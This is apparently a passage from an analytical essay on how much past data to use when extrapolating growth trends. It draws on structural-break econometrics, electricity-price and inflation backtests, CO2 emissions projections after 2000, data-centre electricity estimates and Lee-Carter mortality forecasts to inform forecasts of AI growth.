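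Averaging forecasts made from different lengths of past data reduces the error when there is a break and adds little when there isn't. In Pesaran and Pick's calculations for 100 observations, averaging raised the squared error by at most 0.013 times the shocks' variance when there was no break, compared with using all the data. With a break of one standard deviation, it lowered the error by 0.19 to 0.40 times that variance. Averaging growth rates or logarithms is best, because averaging the projected values would bring back the upward bias in the mean.

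#### Weights that fade with age

Another way is to multiply the weight of each observation by a constant γ, slightly below one, for every step back in time. This suits gradual change, where no single date separates old data from new. But choosing γ is much like choosing a window length. As the record grows, the precision of the estimated growth rate levels off at about that of an equally weighted window of (1+γ)/(1−γ) observations, which is 39 for γ = 0.95 and 199 for γ = 0.99. Pesaran and Pick found that the choice between these two values affected accuracy more than the date of the break did. The lower value did better when breaks were large, and the higher value when they were small.

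#### Keeping the old data that still fit

Forecasters who detect breaks can still use data from before the latest one. *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks* (Anatolyev and Kitov, 2007) describes a method that keeps every observation but gives each stretch between breaks its own weight. The method reduced squared errors in the paper's simulations.

Electricity forecasters have tried keeping only the older periods that resemble the present. Nasiadka, Nitka and Weron (2022), in *Calibration window selection based on changepoint detection for forecasting electricity prices*, divided two years of German prices at up to twelve breaks. They dropped any period whose median price fell outside the usual range of prices since the latest break. This reduced the typical forecast error by 1.7 percent compared with using the full two years, but the difference was not statistically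 significant. Averaging forecasts from six windows, without looking for breaks, reduced the error by 8 percent.

#### Damping the trend

Damping changes how long the forecaster expects current growth to last, while the methods so far change the estimate of that growth. If g is the latest estimate of yearly log growth, a damped forecast adds φg to the logarithm of the quantity in the first year, φ²g in the second and so on, with φ below one. For g = 0.5 and φ = 0.9, the quantity grows 19-fold over ten years, compared with 148-fold under the undamped trend.

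Damping the trend reduces the error if a short window happened to catch unusually fast growth. But standard damping pulls growth towards zero, while averaging over windows of different lengths pulls it towards the older rate. If growth has recently slowed, damping lowers the forecast and averaging raises it. If fast growth continues, damping makes the forecast too low, as would including older data from a period of slower growth.

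### Tests on electricity prices

*Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (Serafin and Nitka, 2025) forecasts next-day electricity prices in three markets from 2021 to 2024, a period that includes the energy crisis, when prices in Germany and Spain became far more volatile. It compares three approaches using the same model: a single window of 728 days, the average of forecasts from six windows (56, 84, 112, 714, 721 and 728 days), and the average of forecasts from all 673 window lengths between 56 and 728 days. The table shows how much each average reduced the typical error compared with the single 728-day window.

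| Market | Windows averaged | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 6 | 16% | 13% | 18% | 5% |
| Germany | 673 | 11% | 11% | 7% | 6% |
| Spain | 6 | 5% | 6% | 11% | 12% |
| Spain | 673 | 6% | 3% | 9% | 11% |
| New England | 6 | 3% | 4% | 10% | 3% worse |
| New England | 673 | 2% | 4% | 5% | 2% |

Averaging all 673 windows improved the forecast in every market and year. Averaging only six improved it in eleven of the twelve cases, and was more accurate than averaging all 673 in nine. According to *LASSO Principal Component Averaging*, adding more windows can make the average less useful because long windows come to dominate it. Forecasts from 727 and 728 days of data, for example, are almost identical, but a simple average counts both. Averaging three short and three long windows gives the two groups equal weight.

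Researchers had already proposed these six lengths in 2019, so the results from 2021 onwards are a fair test of them. The lengths do not work in every market, since they failed in New England in 2024. Serafin and Nitka did not report results for a short window on its own, so their comparison supports adding short windows to long ones but does not show whether short windows could replace them. They also note that electricity forecasters usually do better with too much data than with too little.

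The most accurate method in eleven of the twelve cases also used old data selectively. For each forecast, it picked the past days whose prices, expected demand and other conditions were most like the present, however long ago they were. Age is only a rough guide to whether data are still relevant, and electricity forecasters have enough other information to judge relevance more accurately.

### Tests on inflation and share returns

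Hassler and Pohle (2019), in *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity*, tested windows of past data of different lengths on monthly figures for 12-month US inflation. The data ran from 1948 to 2017, and the forecasts began in 1988. The table gives the mean squared error of their best forecasting method for each window.

| Window | One month ahead | Six months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.132 | 1.64 |
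| 10 years | 0.102 | 1.60 |
| 15 years | 0.103 | 1.61 |
| 20 years | 0.103 | 1.54 |
| 30 years | 0.104 | 1.60 |
| All past data | 0.105 | 1.62 |

Hassler and Pohle recommend a medium window of 10 to 20 years. For forecasts one month ahead, a five-year window had an error 30 percent higher than a ten-year window, while using all past data raised the error by only 3 percent. Six months ahead, the difference between too short and too long a window was much smaller for the best methods. But a standard autoregression, which predicts inflation from its own recent values, had about twice the squared error with five years of data as with twenty.

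Their tests also included exponential smoothing, a family of methods that give older data less weight. The software decided for each series whether to add a trend and whether to damp it. For US inflation, measured over the previous year, exponential smoothing had a squared error 15 to 82 percent higher than that of their preferred method, depending on the horizon. This is weak evidence about damping, since the software used it only some of the time and inflation doesn't grow exponentially.

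Pesaran and Pick tested their methods on weekly returns from 20 share-index futures. Using only the data after the latest detected break gave the largest typical error of the methods they compared. Averaging forecasts from different windows reduced that error by about 3 percent, and the improvement was statistically significant for eight of the 20 series. But a single window of 85 weeks did almost exactly as well as the average, and using all past data was only slightly worse.

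### From days to years

The AI series that O'Neill and colleagues fitted have between 6 and 47 observations. A 56-day window of electricity prices, one of the shortest in those tests, has more observations than any of them. Hassler and Pohle's medium window has 120 to 240 observations and covers more time than most AI series. An AI forecaster therefore can't use their result to choose between three and six years of data.

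AI forecasters also have fewer chances to check their methods. A common way to choose a window is to backtest several on the latest data. Pesaran and Timmermann used the last quarter of each simulated series, which gave them at least 25 test observations. The same share of a series with 12 yearly values is only three observations. Electricity forecasters can score a new forecast every day, but someone who forecasts AI five years ahead has to wait five years for each result.

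Choosing the wrong window also increases forecast error more at longer horizons. For a simulated break of 0.75 standard deviations whose date is known, using all the data gives a squared error one step ahead about a third higher than using only the data since the break. Ten steps ahead, the squared error from using all the data is nearly three times that from using only the data since the break, because estimation error grows faster with the horizon than the effect of future shocks does. If a break is that large and its date is known, the case for a short window is much stronger when forecasting years ahead than days ahead.

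But these calculations assume that growth won't change again before the forecast date, which is reasonable for tomorrow's electricity price but much less so for a ten-year forecast. Pesaran and Timmermann note that if another break is possible, a forecaster also has to consider what growth rates it might bring. After several breaks, early data are less useful if growth rates have moved steadily in one direction, but they can be more useful than recent data if growth rates have tended to return to earlier levels. If growth has changed about every five years, it will probably change at least once more during a ten-year forecast, and data from after the latest break don't show how large past changes were.

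## What happened when emissions forecasters trusted recent trends?

Carbon dioxide emissions have a much longer record than any AI series, so we can see how forecasts based on a few years of data turned out. The best-known case began in 2007, when researchers reported that emissions had been growing much faster since 2000. Some of them concluded that the standard projections were already out of date.

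Those projections were the SRES scenarios, published in 2000 by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Each describes how population, the economy and energy use might develop up to 2100 without new climate policies. Among the six main scenarios, for example, A1FI describes rapid economic growth based on fossil fuels, and A1B describes rapid growth with a more balanced mix of energy sources. The IPCC did not say how likely each scenario was.

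### The acceleration after 2000

*Global and regional drivers of accelerating CO2 emissions* (Raupach, Marland and colleagues, 2007) reported that emissions from fossil fuels and industry grew by 1.1 percent a year in 1990–1999 and by 3.2 percent a year in 2000–2004. A second dataset gave 1.0 percent for the 1990s and 3.3 percent for 2000–2005. The two datasets differed slightly, mainly because of their estimates of Chinese emissions, and the second dataset's last two values were provisional.

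To find the cause, Raupach and colleagues used the Kaya identity, which writes emissions as a product of four factors:

emissions = population × (GDP / population) × (energy / GDP) × (emissions / energy)

The growth rates of the four factors add up to the growth rate of emissions. Population and income per person kept growing at about the same rates as before 2000. But the world had also been using less energy per dollar of output and emitting slightly less carbon per unit of energy. Both declines stopped, so emissions grew faster. Anyone extending the new trend was therefore assuming that the declines would not resume.

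Raupach and colleagues found that emissions since 2000 had grown faster than in A1FI, the most fossil-intensive SRES scenario. That growth was still within the SRES range, because A1FI has the highest emissions only later in the century. Between 2000 and 2010, emissions grow by 2.3 percent a year in A1FI and 3.4 percent in A1B.

### Projections from a new trend

Sheehan (2008), in *The new global growth path*, argued that the world economy had entered a new phase. He relied mainly on a comparison of the four years from 2002 to 2006 with the previous three decades. World GDP grew by 3.5 percent a year in each of those decades, and by 4.9 percent a year from 2002 to 2006. Coal use grew more slowly than other energy use from 1972 to 2002, but over the next four years it grew by 6.1 percent a year, more than twice as fast as other energy use.

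Sheehan argued that the four unusual years had lasting causes, above all the rise of China and India, though he recognised that readers might dismiss those years as a passing boom. China had joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, which gave him a reason for starting in that year that was independent of the growth data. China's energy use had grown less than half as fast as its economy from 1979 to 2001, but faster than its economy from 2001 to 2006. By 2006, China was already using 15 percent more energy than an official Chinese projection published in 2004 had given for 2010, and making more cement than it had given for 2020.

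Sheehan adjusted an International Energy Agency (IEA) projection to reflect these trends, and the result had world emissions growing by 3.1 percent a year between 2000 and 2030. When he adjusted it to start from the same level as the SRES scenarios, it gave 9.7 billion tonnes of carbon (GtC) in 2010, 13.1 in 2020 and 17.1 in 2030. The 2030 figure was 17 percent above A1FI. China accounted for about three fifths of the projected increase after 2004, so the world forecast depended heavily on the forecast for China.

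Garnaut, Howes and colleagues (2008) reached a similar conclusion in *Emissions in the Platinum Age*, though not independently, since Sheehan co-wrote the paper. In their data, CO2 emissions from fossil fuels grew by 2.1 percent a year in 1971–1990, 1.1 percent in 1990–2000 and 2.9 percent in 2000–2005. They also started from an IEA projection and raised its assumptions about economic growth in developing countries and energy use in China. For example, they assumed that the Chinese economy would grow by 9 percent a year until 2015 and 6.8 percent after that. They projected that annual greenhouse-gas emissions would almost double by 2030, to 11 percent above the IPCC's most pessimistic scenario.

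Both papers projected what would happen if governments adopted no further climate policies. The short window of past data affected these projections indirectly, through judgements about which economic changes would last. Neither paper simply extended a line through recent emissions.

Garnaut and colleagues had good reason to distrust existing forecasts. The World Bank had raised its estimates of growth in developing countries for several years running, and the revisions for a single year often added up to two percentage points or more. In 2002, the IEA projected that emissions would grow by 1.8 percent a year until 2030. It projected the same rate in 2007, even though it had raised its forecast of economic growth from 3 to 3.6 percent. Garnaut and colleagues considered the unchanged projection inconsistent with recent experience.

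Sheehan also had a plausible explanation for the low forecasts. World energy use had grown by only 1.3 percent a year from 1989 to 2001, and coal use by 0.4 percent. The collapse of the Soviet Union had reduced energy use there, some European countries had switched from coal to gas or nuclear power, and China had under-reported its coal use. Forecasters who calibrated their models on these years would therefore have treated an unusually slow period as normal. Sheehan wrote that analysts were right not to give too much weight to a few recent observations, but that their projections would therefore be slow to reflect a real change.

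The slow period was also partly an artefact of the data. An edition of the energy statistics published four years earlier showed world coal use falling by 2 percent between 1989 and 2001. The later edition showed a small rise.

### The reply

Van Vuuren and Riahi (2008), in *Do recent emission trends imply higher emissions forever?*, asked whether there was proof that the long-term trend had reversed. They pointed out that emissions in the SRES scenarios grow by 1.4 to 3.4 percent a year from 2000 to 2010. Actual emissions grew by just over 3 percent a year, which was faster than in most of the scenarios but within their range. If the trend had reversed, studies using these scenarios would have underestimated both the effects of climate change and the effort needed to limit it.

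In 2010, Van Vuuren and other scenario modellers used long historical records to argue more generally that a few years of observations are a very poor guide to long-run emissions, because different forces drive emissions over years than over decades. A recession or an investment boom can dominate emissions growth for several years without changing how technology and population develop over a century. They concluded that long-run scenarios should be judged against long-run trends.

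The historical record supports their argument. *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions* (Pedersen, Santos and colleagues, 2021, with Van Vuuren as a co-author) smoothed the emissions data with eight-year moving averages and divided the years since 1960 into periods of faster and slower growth, above or below 1 percent a year. Leaving out very short periods, it found slow growth in 1992–1998, fast growth in 1999–2012 and slow growth again from 2013.

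Emissions grew by an average of 0.6 percent a year in 1992–1998, 2.6 percent in 1999–2012 and 0.8 percent in 2013–2018. These periods lasted six to fourteen years, so a four- or five-year window often falls entirely within one of them. Such a window can give a good estimate of the current growth rate but no information about how long that rate will last.

### How the projections turned out

World emissions from fossil fuels and industry reached about 10.0 GtC in 2018. That year is a fairer test of the projections than 2020, when the pandemic temporarily cut emissions. The table interpolates between the figures Sheehan gives at ten-year intervals for his own projection and the SRES scenarios.

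| Projection | 2010 (GtC) | 2018 (GtC, interpolated) | 2020 (GtC) | 2030 (GtC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B2, the lowest SRES scenario in these years | 8.0 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 10.1 |
| A1FI | 8.7 | 10.6 | 11.2 | 14.6 |
| A1B | 9.7 | 11.6 | 12.1 | 14.0 |
| Sheehan's new growth path | 9.7 | 12.3 | 13.1 | 17.1 |

Sheehan's projection was 23 percent too high by 2018. Emissions would then have had to grow by about 4.6 percent a year for twelve years to reach his figure for 2030, faster than they grew in the boom that led him to make the projection. He thought the six SRES scenarios could no longer describe the main uncertainties, but three of them were above actual emissions in 2018 and three were below.

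The IEA's unchanged forecast did much better. Emissions grew from 7.9 GtC in 2005, as estimated by Raupach and colleagues, to 10.0 GtC in 2018. That is an average of 1.8 percent a year, the rate the IEA had projected in both 2002 and 2007. This was partly luck, because the forecast was too low while the boom continued and slower growth later cancelled out the error.

The acceleration that researchers reported was real and important. Fast growth began around 1999 and lasted until 2012, about seven years after their emissions data ended. A forecaster who ignored it would have been badly wrong about the few years after the data ended, but it was a mistake to expect it to continue until 2030.

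Policy changes also make the projections hard to score. Sheehan's projection assumed that the policies in place in 2006 would continue, although he expected governments to change them. New climate policies later helped to slow emissions, along with cheaper renewable energy and more use of natural gas. His projection might have been closer without those policies, but slower economic growth also slowed emissions, so policy probably doesn't explain the whole error.

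### The same record with different windows

The forecasts by Sheehan and by Garnaut and colleagues used a lot of information besides past emissions, so their errors don't isolate the effect of the calibration window. A backtest that only extends past growth rates can isolate it. The table uses the growth rates that Garnaut and colleagues report for each period, combined where a window covers more than one period. The backtest forecasts start from 6.9 GtC in 2000 and 7.9 GtC in 2005. Actual emissions were about 9.5 GtC in 2012 and 10.0 GtC in 2018.

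| Last year of data | Calibration window | Yearly growth | Forecast for 2012 (GtC) | Forecast for 2018 (GtC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 10 years | 1.1% | 7.9 (17% too low) | 8.4 (16% too low) |
| 2000 | 29 years | 1.8% | 8.5 (11% too low) | 9.4 (6% too low) |
| 2005 | 5 years | 2.9% | 9.7 (2% too high) | 11.5 (15% too high) |
| 2005 | 15 years | 1.7% | 8.9 (6% too low) | 9.8 (2% too low) |
| 2005 | 34 years | 1.9% | 9.0 (5% too low) | 10.1 (1% too high) |

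For forecasts made in 2005, the best length of past data depended on the forecast horizon. Using the previous five years gave the best forecast for 2012, because the boom was still going on, but the worst for 2018. Under the break-even rule for structural breaks, the horizon doesn't matter, but the rule fails here because growth changed again in about 2013.

The forecasts made in 2000 were all too low. The ten-year window did worst because it covered only the 1990s, when emissions grew slowly. A forecaster who used the latest decade in 2000 and the latest five years in 2005 would have raised the projected growth rate from 1.1 to 2.9 percent. With all the data since 1971, the estimate would have risen only from 1.8 to 1.9 percent.

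The long window forecast 2018 well because growth after 2005 included both fast and slow years, as it had since 1971. If the boom had lasted until 2018, the five-year window would have been more accurate for that year too. 2012 and 2018 are also convenient choices, because 2012 comes at the end of the fast period and 2018 well into the slow one. The long window starts in 1971 because that is the first year in Garnaut and colleagues' published table.

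This is one global series, and all the forecasts come from the same episode. One episode can show that a real acceleration can mislead a long-range forecast, but not how often this happens. Emissions also grow much more slowly than AI series. The gap between 1.9 and 2.9 percent a year grows to about 13 percent after thirteen years. For training compute, even a modest proportional error in the growth rate would produce a far larger gap.

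### Emissions in the middle of the range

Some researchers kept worrying that the scenarios were too low until the boom was over. The Garnaut Climate Change Review's *Global emissions trends* (2011) argued that the 2008 financial crisis had reduced long-term growth in developed countries but had not ended the faster growth of the early 2000s. In 2013 Peters and colleagues reported that emissions were tracking the high end of the scenarios and questioned whether even that was high enough. Growth had begun to slow by then, but a year of data was hardly enough to show it.

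Pedersen and colleagues later compared actual emissions since 1990 with four generations of scenarios, including the SRES set. Over the whole period, emissions grew by 1.7 percent a year, fairly close to the medium scenarios in each generation. Peters and colleagues had made their comparison near the end of fourteen years of fast growth, while Pedersen and colleagues also included several years of slower growth on either side.

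Their method also has weaknesses. They used compound annual growth rates, so the result can change with the end date. The newest generation of scenarios starts in 2005 or later, which leaves at most thirteen years for comparison, much of it during the boom. These scenarios have therefore been tested over a much shorter period than those from the early 1990s.

A forecaster could also get the world total nearly right despite large regional errors, because those errors offset each other. In the mostly rich countries of the OECD, actual trends were close to the scenarios with more sustainable development. Elsewhere, they were closer to the scenarios with rapid growth or strong competition between regions. Sheehan had therefore identified a real problem, because the scenarios that best matched the world as a whole did not describe growth in developing countries well.

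Growth rates and totals can also give different impressions. Cumulative emissions from 2005 to 2020 were about 168 GtC, close to the total in RCP8.5, a high scenario from the newest generation. The totals were close because emissions had risen quickly at first and the scenarios had had little time to diverge. Someone looking at this total could reasonably say the world was on the high path, even though annual emissions growth had fallen well below the rate in RCP8.5.

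Pedersen and colleagues stress that the scenarios are not predictions, so none of this counts as a successful forecast in the usual sense. The scenario writers wanted to cover a wide range of plausible futures, and a wide enough range will usually include the outcome. Because they gave no probabilities, nobody can calculate whether the range was too wide or too narrow, as one can for a prediction interval.

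However, people did use single scenarios as forecasts. In the 1990s, researchers often chose a medium-high scenario called IS92a as their reference case. Later, many treated RCP8.5 as "business as usual", although its developers had placed it near the 90th percentile of published scenarios. Fast emissions growth from 1999 to 2012 may have made RCP8.5 seem a reasonable choice. Growth in global emissions turned out to be closer to IS92a than to RCP8.5.

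### What a century of data leaves open

Forecasters who simply extend a much longer trend to avoid the problem of short booms and slumps get implausible results. According to Pedersen and colleagues, emissions grew by an average of 2.5 percent a year from 1900 to 2018. If they kept growing at that rate, they would reach about 76 GtC in 2100. Growth at the 1.7 percent average since 1990 would give about 40 GtC, and growth at the 0.8 percent average of 2013–2018 would give about 19 GtC. SSP5-8.5, the highest scenario prepared for the IPCC's sixth assessment, has emissions of 34 GtC in that year.

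Srikrishnan, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Highest CO2 Emissions Scenarios Are Extreme Given Observations and Expert Judgements*, used about a century of data in a simple model of the world economy. In the model, population and output influence each other, and four kinds of energy technology determine how much carbon each unit of output produces. The first is a pre-industrial technology with no fossil emissions. Coal replaces it, followed by oil and gas, and eventually by renewable and nuclear energy. They assumed no climate policies beyond those already in place and no technology for removing carbon from the air.

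They fitted the model to historical data on population, GDP per person and emissions, and treated all its parameters as uncertain. They also used expert forecasts of economic growth and emissions. In their standard case, the 90 percent interval for emissions in 2100 runs from 6 to 28 GtC. Emissions were 10 GtC in 2018, so the interval ranges from a fall of 0.6 percent a year to growth of 1.3 percent a year. Even the top of the interval is far below what emissions would reach if they kept growing at the century's average rate, because the model includes limits to fossil fuels and a switch to clean energy.

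The historical data gave little evidence of how fast that switch would happen. Renewable and nuclear energy still supplied a small share of the world's energy, and coal, oil and gas had each spread at different rates, so there was no single pattern to copy. Srikrishnan and colleagues therefore had to supply a prior for the year in which clean technology gets halfway to its maximum share. A prior is a probability distribution that represents what they believed before they fitted the model to the data.

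The paper describes its standard prior as peaking in 2100 and giving only a 2.5 percent chance that the halfway point comes before 2050. Elsewhere it calls the standard prior uniform, which doesn't match this description. In a more pessimistic case, the chance that the halfway point comes before 2100 is only 2.5 percent. The halfway year had the largest direct effect on cumulative emissions of any parameter in the model.

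Despite this, changing the prior had only a modest effect on the likely range of total emissions from 2018 to 2100, which was 700–1,800 GtC in the standard case and 800–1,700 GtC in the pessimistic one. The paper does report a higher chance of very high emissions in the pessimistic case. The comparison tests only slower adoption of clean energy. Srikrishnan and colleagues did not run a case with much faster adoption than their standard prior assumes, which could have lowered the range.

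Reducing the assumed fossil fuel resources from 6,000 to 3,000 GtC lowered the top of the 90 percent interval for emissions in 2100 from 28 to 23 GtC. Raising them to 10,000 GtC made little difference, because the economy wouldn't reach that limit before clean technology took over. In the model, unlike in SSP5-8.5, coal cannot regain a larger share of energy, which also limits how high emissions can go.

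The results support treating SSP5-8.5 as an extreme case. Its total emissions for 2018–2100 are about 2,100 GtC, and the chance of exceeding them is less than 1 percent in the model. But SSP3-7.0, with emissions of 23 GtC in 2100, falls within the 90 percent interval, and Srikrishnan and colleagues considered it a better baseline for studying climate risk. Later studies of current policies have lowered the plausible range further. According to a review on Skeptical Science, a website that explains climate research, these studies largely rule out both scenarios unless governments reverse current policies and technology trends.

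The later studies had evidence on clean energy and policy that the century-long record could not contain. A few recent years had misled forecasters about how long the emissions boom would last, but recent data were the only direct evidence of how quickly the new technologies were spreading.

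## What do data-centre electricity and mortality forecasts show?

Emissions growth sped up once after 2000 and then slowed. Data-centre electricity use grew fast after 2000, then hardly at all, then fast again. We can check whether a method of choosing how much past data to use worked at both of these changes in growth. Death rates allow a different test, because demographers have forecast them for the same countries using several lengths of past data and measured the errors.

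### A boom, a plateau and another boom

Nobody compiles official statistics on the world's data-centre electricity use, according to AGCI's *March 2020 Research Review* (2020), so every figure comes from a model. Jonathan Koomey, an American energy researcher, estimated in 2008 that data centres had used about 71 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2000 and 153 TWh in 2005. By those estimates, use grew nearly 17 percent a year, mostly because companies bought many cheap servers.

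Steep projections were still appearing ten years later. *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology* (Andrae and Edler, 2015) set out three scenarios for 2030. In the middle one, data centres use 2,967 TWh, or 7.5 percent of the world's electricity, up from 1 percent in 2010. The scenarios range from 3 to 13 percent, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Data centres electricity consumption expected to soar by 2030*. The middle scenario implies growth of about 15 percent a year for two decades, close to the rate of the early 2000s.

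Andrae and Edler based their forecast on device sales, data traffic and the electricity needed to handle that traffic, rather than extrapolating from past electricity use. Data-centre traffic was growing by about 25 percent a year, and they expected efficiency to improve more slowly than that.

Efficiency gains offset most of the effect of growth in computing on data centres' electricity use between 2010 and 2018. Masanet and colleagues estimated that use from the equipment in data centres in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020). They found that it rose by only 6 percent over the period, to 205 TWh, while the amount of computing grew by 550 percent, as Axios reported in *Study: Data centers use less energy than expected* (2020). Servers did more work per unit of electricity, operators ran several virtual servers on one machine, and large new facilities wasted less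 power on cooling.

As with the Kaya identity for emissions, it helps to split the total into factors:

electricity = computing × (electricity / computing)

A 550 percent increase in computing over eight years is growth of 26 percent a year. For total electricity use to rise by only 6 percent over the same period, electricity per unit of computing must have fallen by about 20 percent a year. The total was therefore nearly flat because two fast trends almost cancelled out. If electricity per unit of computing had fallen by 10 percent a year instead, with the same growth in computing, total use would have grown by about 14 percent a year. A trend line fitted to the total doesn't show this sensitivity, because the total can be equally flat whether the two underlying trends are slow or fast.

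AGCI's review noted in 2020 that AI needs a great deal of computing and might speed up the growth in demand. The Bren School's *Researchers have developed the most detailed model to date*, an announcement from Masanet's university, also warned against complacency. The surge in AI investment then raised demand for computing faster than efficiency improved. The IEA estimates that data centres used 415 TWh of electricity in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025, an increase of 17 percent.

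The 2015 projection still looks too high, because use would have to grow by 44 percent a year from 2025 to reach 2,967 TWh in 2030. Andrae has since lowered his predictions, and told the trade publication DatacenterDynamics that the high figures people were still quoting in 2021 seemed too high to him as well. But in *New perspectives on internet electricity use in 2030*, he also criticises studies that use past power consumption to predict the next decade despite unprecedented growth in data traffic, and studies that assume chips will go on improving at the old pace.

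### What each window would have predicted

The table combines estimates from Koomey for 2000 and 2005, Masanet and colleagues for 2010 (194 TWh) and 2018, and the IEA for 2025. A forecaster in 2020 would have had data up to 2018. The short window for that forecast covers eight years because the series has no value between 2010 and 2018, but electricity use was so flat that a five-year window would have given much the same result.

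| Forecast made in | Calibration window | Yearly growth | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 2000–2005, the whole record | 17% | 329 TWh in 2010 | 194 TWh (forecast 69% too high) |
| 2010 | 2005–2010 | 4.9% | 285 TWh in 2018 | 205 TWh (39% too high) |
| 2010 | 2000–2010 | 10.6% | 435 TWh in 2018 | 205 TWh (112% too high) |
| 2020 | 2010–2018 | 0.7% | 215 TWh in 2025 | 485 TWh (56% too low) |
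| 2020 | 2000–2018 | 6.1% | 310 TWh in 2025 | 485 TWh (36% too low) |

In 2005 the record covered only five years, so the forecaster could not choose a longer window, and the forecast was badly wrong. By 2010 growth had begun to slow. The short window included part of the slowdown, but half of the long window still covered the boom, and the forecast based on it was more than twice the outcome.

In 2020 the short window would have given a worse forecast than the long one. It covered only the plateau, so it would have predicted almost no growth just before AI demand began to rise quickly. The long window did better partly by luck, because its higher forecast came from a boom in cheap servers fifteen years earlier that was unrelated to AI.

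Averaging the short and long growth rates gives forecasts of 352 TWh for 2018 and 258 TWh for 2025. Neither forecast is good, and in each year one of the windows alone does better. But the average's largest error is a factor of 1.9, compared with 2.1 for the long window and 2.3 for the short one. This illustrates why forecasters average windows, but two dates are not much evidence that they should.

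The backtest also overstates how well forecasters could have done in 2010, because it uses an estimate published in 2020. The joined series is also less certain than it looks in the table. Hintemann, who runs another global model, put use in 2020 at 400 TWh, about twice the level that Masanet and colleagues' work implies. If he was right, use barely grew between 2020 and 2024, and the new boom began later than the table suggests. The IEA's own figures rise by 17 percent between 2024 and 2025, however, so the boom isn't an artefact of joining the sources.

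### How the Lee-Carter model works

Mortality forecasters have better data and a standard method, which Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter published in 1992. It reduces the death rates at all ages to one trend over time:

ln m(x,t) = a(x) + b(x) × k(t)

Here m(x,t) is the death rate at age x in year t, and a(x) is the average of its logarithm over the calibration window. The index k(t) describes the general level of mortality in year t, and b(x) describes how strongly the death rate at age x responds to changes in k. If b is 0.02 for 70-year-olds and k falls by 1 in a year, their death rate falls by about 2 percent.

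To make a forecast, demographers keep a(x) and b(x) fixed and extend k, usually as a random walk with drift. As with share prices, the start date affects the estimated drift. The start date also matters for b(x), because keeping b(x) fixed means assuming that mortality will continue to fall fastest at the ages where it fell fastest in the past.

Booth, Maindonald and Smith (2002), in *Age-time interactions in mortality projection*, describe how control of infectious diseases in the first half of the twentieth century mainly reduced deaths among the young. Deaths from chronic diseases among older people rose, then began to fall in about 1970. In Australia the two trends cancelled out in the 1960s, and mortality hardly changed for a decade.

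### Choosing the straightest stretch

Booth, Maindonald and Smith had Australian death rates for 1907–1999. For every possible start year, they measured how much worse the model fitted when they forced k onto a straight line. The fit worsened sharply for periods that began before 1968, so they used 1968–1999. The pattern of mortality decline across ages was also fairly stable in those years.

With this window, forecast life expectancy rises from 79.6 years in 1999 to 92.0 in 2050, with a 95 percent interval of 85.1 to 99.8. Australia's statistics bureau projected 84.9 years for 2051, assuming that gains would gradually fall to zero. The journal version, *Applying Lee-Carter under conditions of variable mortality decline*, reports that the modified method gives higher life expectancy than the original and halves the forecast error. But the modified method also fits k to recorded deaths differently,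 so these results can't be attributed to the shorter window alone.

When a forecaster picks the straightest stretch of a record, the scatter around the line is small because of that choice, and later values may stray further from the line. Booth, Maindonald and Smith acknowledge that it becomes less reasonable to expect such small deviations to continue the further ahead the forecast goes.

Their intervals follow the error formula K²(τ + τ²/m). The interval one year ahead is widest for the 1907–1999 window, because the model treats the stagnation of the 1960s and the later acceleration as random noise, which makes K large. The interval from the 1968–1999 window starts narrower but widens faster, because that window contains only 31 yearly changes, compared with 92 in the longer one. If K were the same for both windows, the typical error by 2050 would be 30 percent larger for the shorter one.

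A shorter window of past data can raise or lower a forecast. In *The choice among past trends as a basis for the prediction of future trends in old-age mortality*, Janssen and Kunst (2007) projected life expectancy at age 80 in seven European countries. Across their alternative projections, it rose by an average of 2.3 years for men and 4.0 for women by 2050. Using 25 years of data instead of 50 produced larger gains for men and smaller gains for women. They concluded that forecasters should study past trends and their causes before projecting them.

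### Testing three windows on ten countries

None of these projections to 2050 can be scored yet, but the model can be tested on past data. In *Lee-Carter mortality forecasting*, Booth, Hyndman and colleagues (2006) fitted it to data ending in 1985 for men and women in ten countries, then compared its forecasts for 1986–2000 with actual mortality. They tried a long window starting in 1900 or 1921, one starting in 1950, and a short one, chosen by the straight-line criterion, starting between 1962 and 1976.

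They also varied whether the forecast starts from the death rates that the model fits for 1985 or from the rates observed that year. The table gives the average error in life expectancy, in years. Each range covers four ways of adjusting k.

| Calibration window | Starting from fitted rates | Starting from observed rates |
|---|---|---|
| Long (from 1900 or 1921) | 0.78–1.81 | 0.72–0.83 |
| From 1950 | 0.76–0.96 | 0.74–0.76 |
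| Short (from 1962–1976) | 0.49–0.54 | 0.48–0.50 |

The short window had the smallest error in every case. Compared with the long window, it cut the error by 31 to 41 percent when forecasts started from observed rates, and by 31 to 73 percent when they started from fitted rates. But for death rates at individual ages, the three windows were almost equally accurate when forecasts started from observed rates. Much of the long window's extra error came from a fitted line that missed the latest data, which a forecaster can fix by starting from observed rates, without discarding any data.

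*Comparing strategies for matching mortality forecasts to the most recently observed data* (Stoeldraijer, van Duin and colleagues, 2018) found something similar for life expectancy at age 65. Starting forecasts from observed death rates reduced the average error five years ahead from 0.38 to 0.22 years when all the data windows began in 1960. The gain was largest in the United Kingdom, where progress had sped up in the last decade.

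Of the three complete methods that Booth and colleagues compared, the one with the middle window, which starts in 1950, had the largest error for men, at 1.05 years, compared with 0.89 for the long window and 0.69 for the short. The methods also differ in other details, but a likely reason is that the stagnation of the 1960s makes up a much larger share of a window that starts in 1950 than of one that starts in 1900.

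This test supports only limited conclusions. The twenty populations all lived through the same fifteen years, when progress that had begun around 1970 continued, so they are far from being twenty independent trials. Booth and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in life-expectancy error between their five complete methods, and they warn that longer forecasts may show a different pattern.

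Evidence from the Netherlands is weaker still. *Impact of different mortality forecasting methods and explicit assumptions* (Stoeldraijer, van Duin and colleagues, 2013) compared ten published projections of Dutch life expectancy in 2050, which differed by up to 5.7 years for women and 6.6 for men. When the researchers applied six methods to the same data for 1970–2009, with the same starting rates, the spread fell to 2.1 years for women and 1.8 for men. They concluded that choices such as the historical period matter more than the method.

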